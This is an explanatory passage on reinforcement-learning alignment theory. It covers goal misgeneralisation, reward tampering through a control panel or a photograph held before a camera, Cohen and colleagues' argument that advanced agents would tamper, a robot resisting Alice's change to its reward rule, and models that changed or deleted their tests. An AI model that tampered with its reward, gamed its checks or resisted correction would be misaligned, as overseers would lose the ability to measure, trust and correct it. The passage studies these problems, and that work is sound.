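So far, "an agent that maximises reward" has meant an agent whose behaviour earns a high return. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that such an agent doesn't necessarily want reward. In many training methods, reward is a number in the formula that updates the policy, and the update makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The finished policy may never observe a reward, and what it pursues depends on which habits and aims the updates strengthened.

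Suppose Alice trains a robot in buildings where the workshop is always on the left. "Go to the workshop" and "go left" earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the robot learns. In a building with the workshop on the right, they lead to different places. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game in which the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

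That reward specified the task correctly, so this failure differs from those in the last section, where the reward was written wrongly or measured badly. It's also hard to detect before the robot enters a new building. Richens and colleagues note that we can fully work out an agent's reward from its behaviour only if we see its best policy in several environments.

Turner's argument has limits. Reward is AIXI's goal because its formula chooses actions for their predicted reward. The same is true of any system that plans with a learned model of reward while it acts. Varied training also rules out many alternative goals. If the workshop is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a robot that always goes left earns less reward, and further training changes its behaviour. But no finite set of buildings can rule out every alternative, and one of them, "make the reward signal as high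 as possible", fits every building perfectly.

### Altering the signal

An agent that aims to maximise the reward it receives has a reason to interfere with that reward. Suppose a robot's workshop contains a control panel that sets its reward. Careful assembly earns 2 per step, which is a return of 20 at γ = 0.9. If the robot instead spends one step changing the setting to 100 per step, whatever it does, its return is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. The robot has made no error, because its return is calculated from the rewards it receives, and the panel sets those rewards.

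In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues distinguish changing the rule that calculates the reward, as with the panel, from changing the information that the rule uses, as with the shaken step counter.

For the first kind, they propose that the agent judge every future by its *current* reward rule. Under that rule, a future in which the robot alters the panel and then stands idle is worth 0 because it contains no assembled parts, so the robot leaves the panel alone. But the same reasoning can make the robot resist legitimate changes. If Alice wants to change the rule so that the robot tidies up instead, the current rule gives tidying a value of 0, and a robot that foresees the change has a reason to stop her. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if its rule will never change, so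 it gains nothing from altering or protecting the rule.

Such an agent can still interfere with the information the rule uses. If the rule counts the finished parts that a camera sees, the agent can put a photograph of finished parts in front of the camera. Replacing reward with a utility function on histories, as in the generalised AIXI, doesn't help if the histories consist of observations, because the photograph produces the same observations as real parts. The designer has to base the reward on what the agent believes about the actual parts. How well this works depends on how good the agent's model is and whether the designer can identify what represents the parts in it.

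Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover the possibility by itself. During training, the hypotheses "reward depends on the parts" and "reward depends on what the camera sees" predict the same rewards. An agent that plans ahead may find it worthwhile to test which is true, just as AIXI pressed the right-hand button in the two-program example. If it covers the camera with a photograph and the reward rises, the second hypothesis was right, and the agent will then expect more reward from using the photograph than from any amount of assembly.

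Turner replies that training strengthens only what the agent has done. A robot that has never touched the panel has never received reward from it, and may have learned to care about assembly instead. It might even avoid the panel if it can foresee that using it would change its aims. This argument is plausible for a policy trained only on assembly. It is less reassuring when an agent can easily stumble on tampering during training, as with the models that changed or deleted their tests, because each success then makes tampering more likely. Developers can protect the tests and restore them before each check, but a general agent would have to work in many places where nobody has secured the equivalent of the panel.
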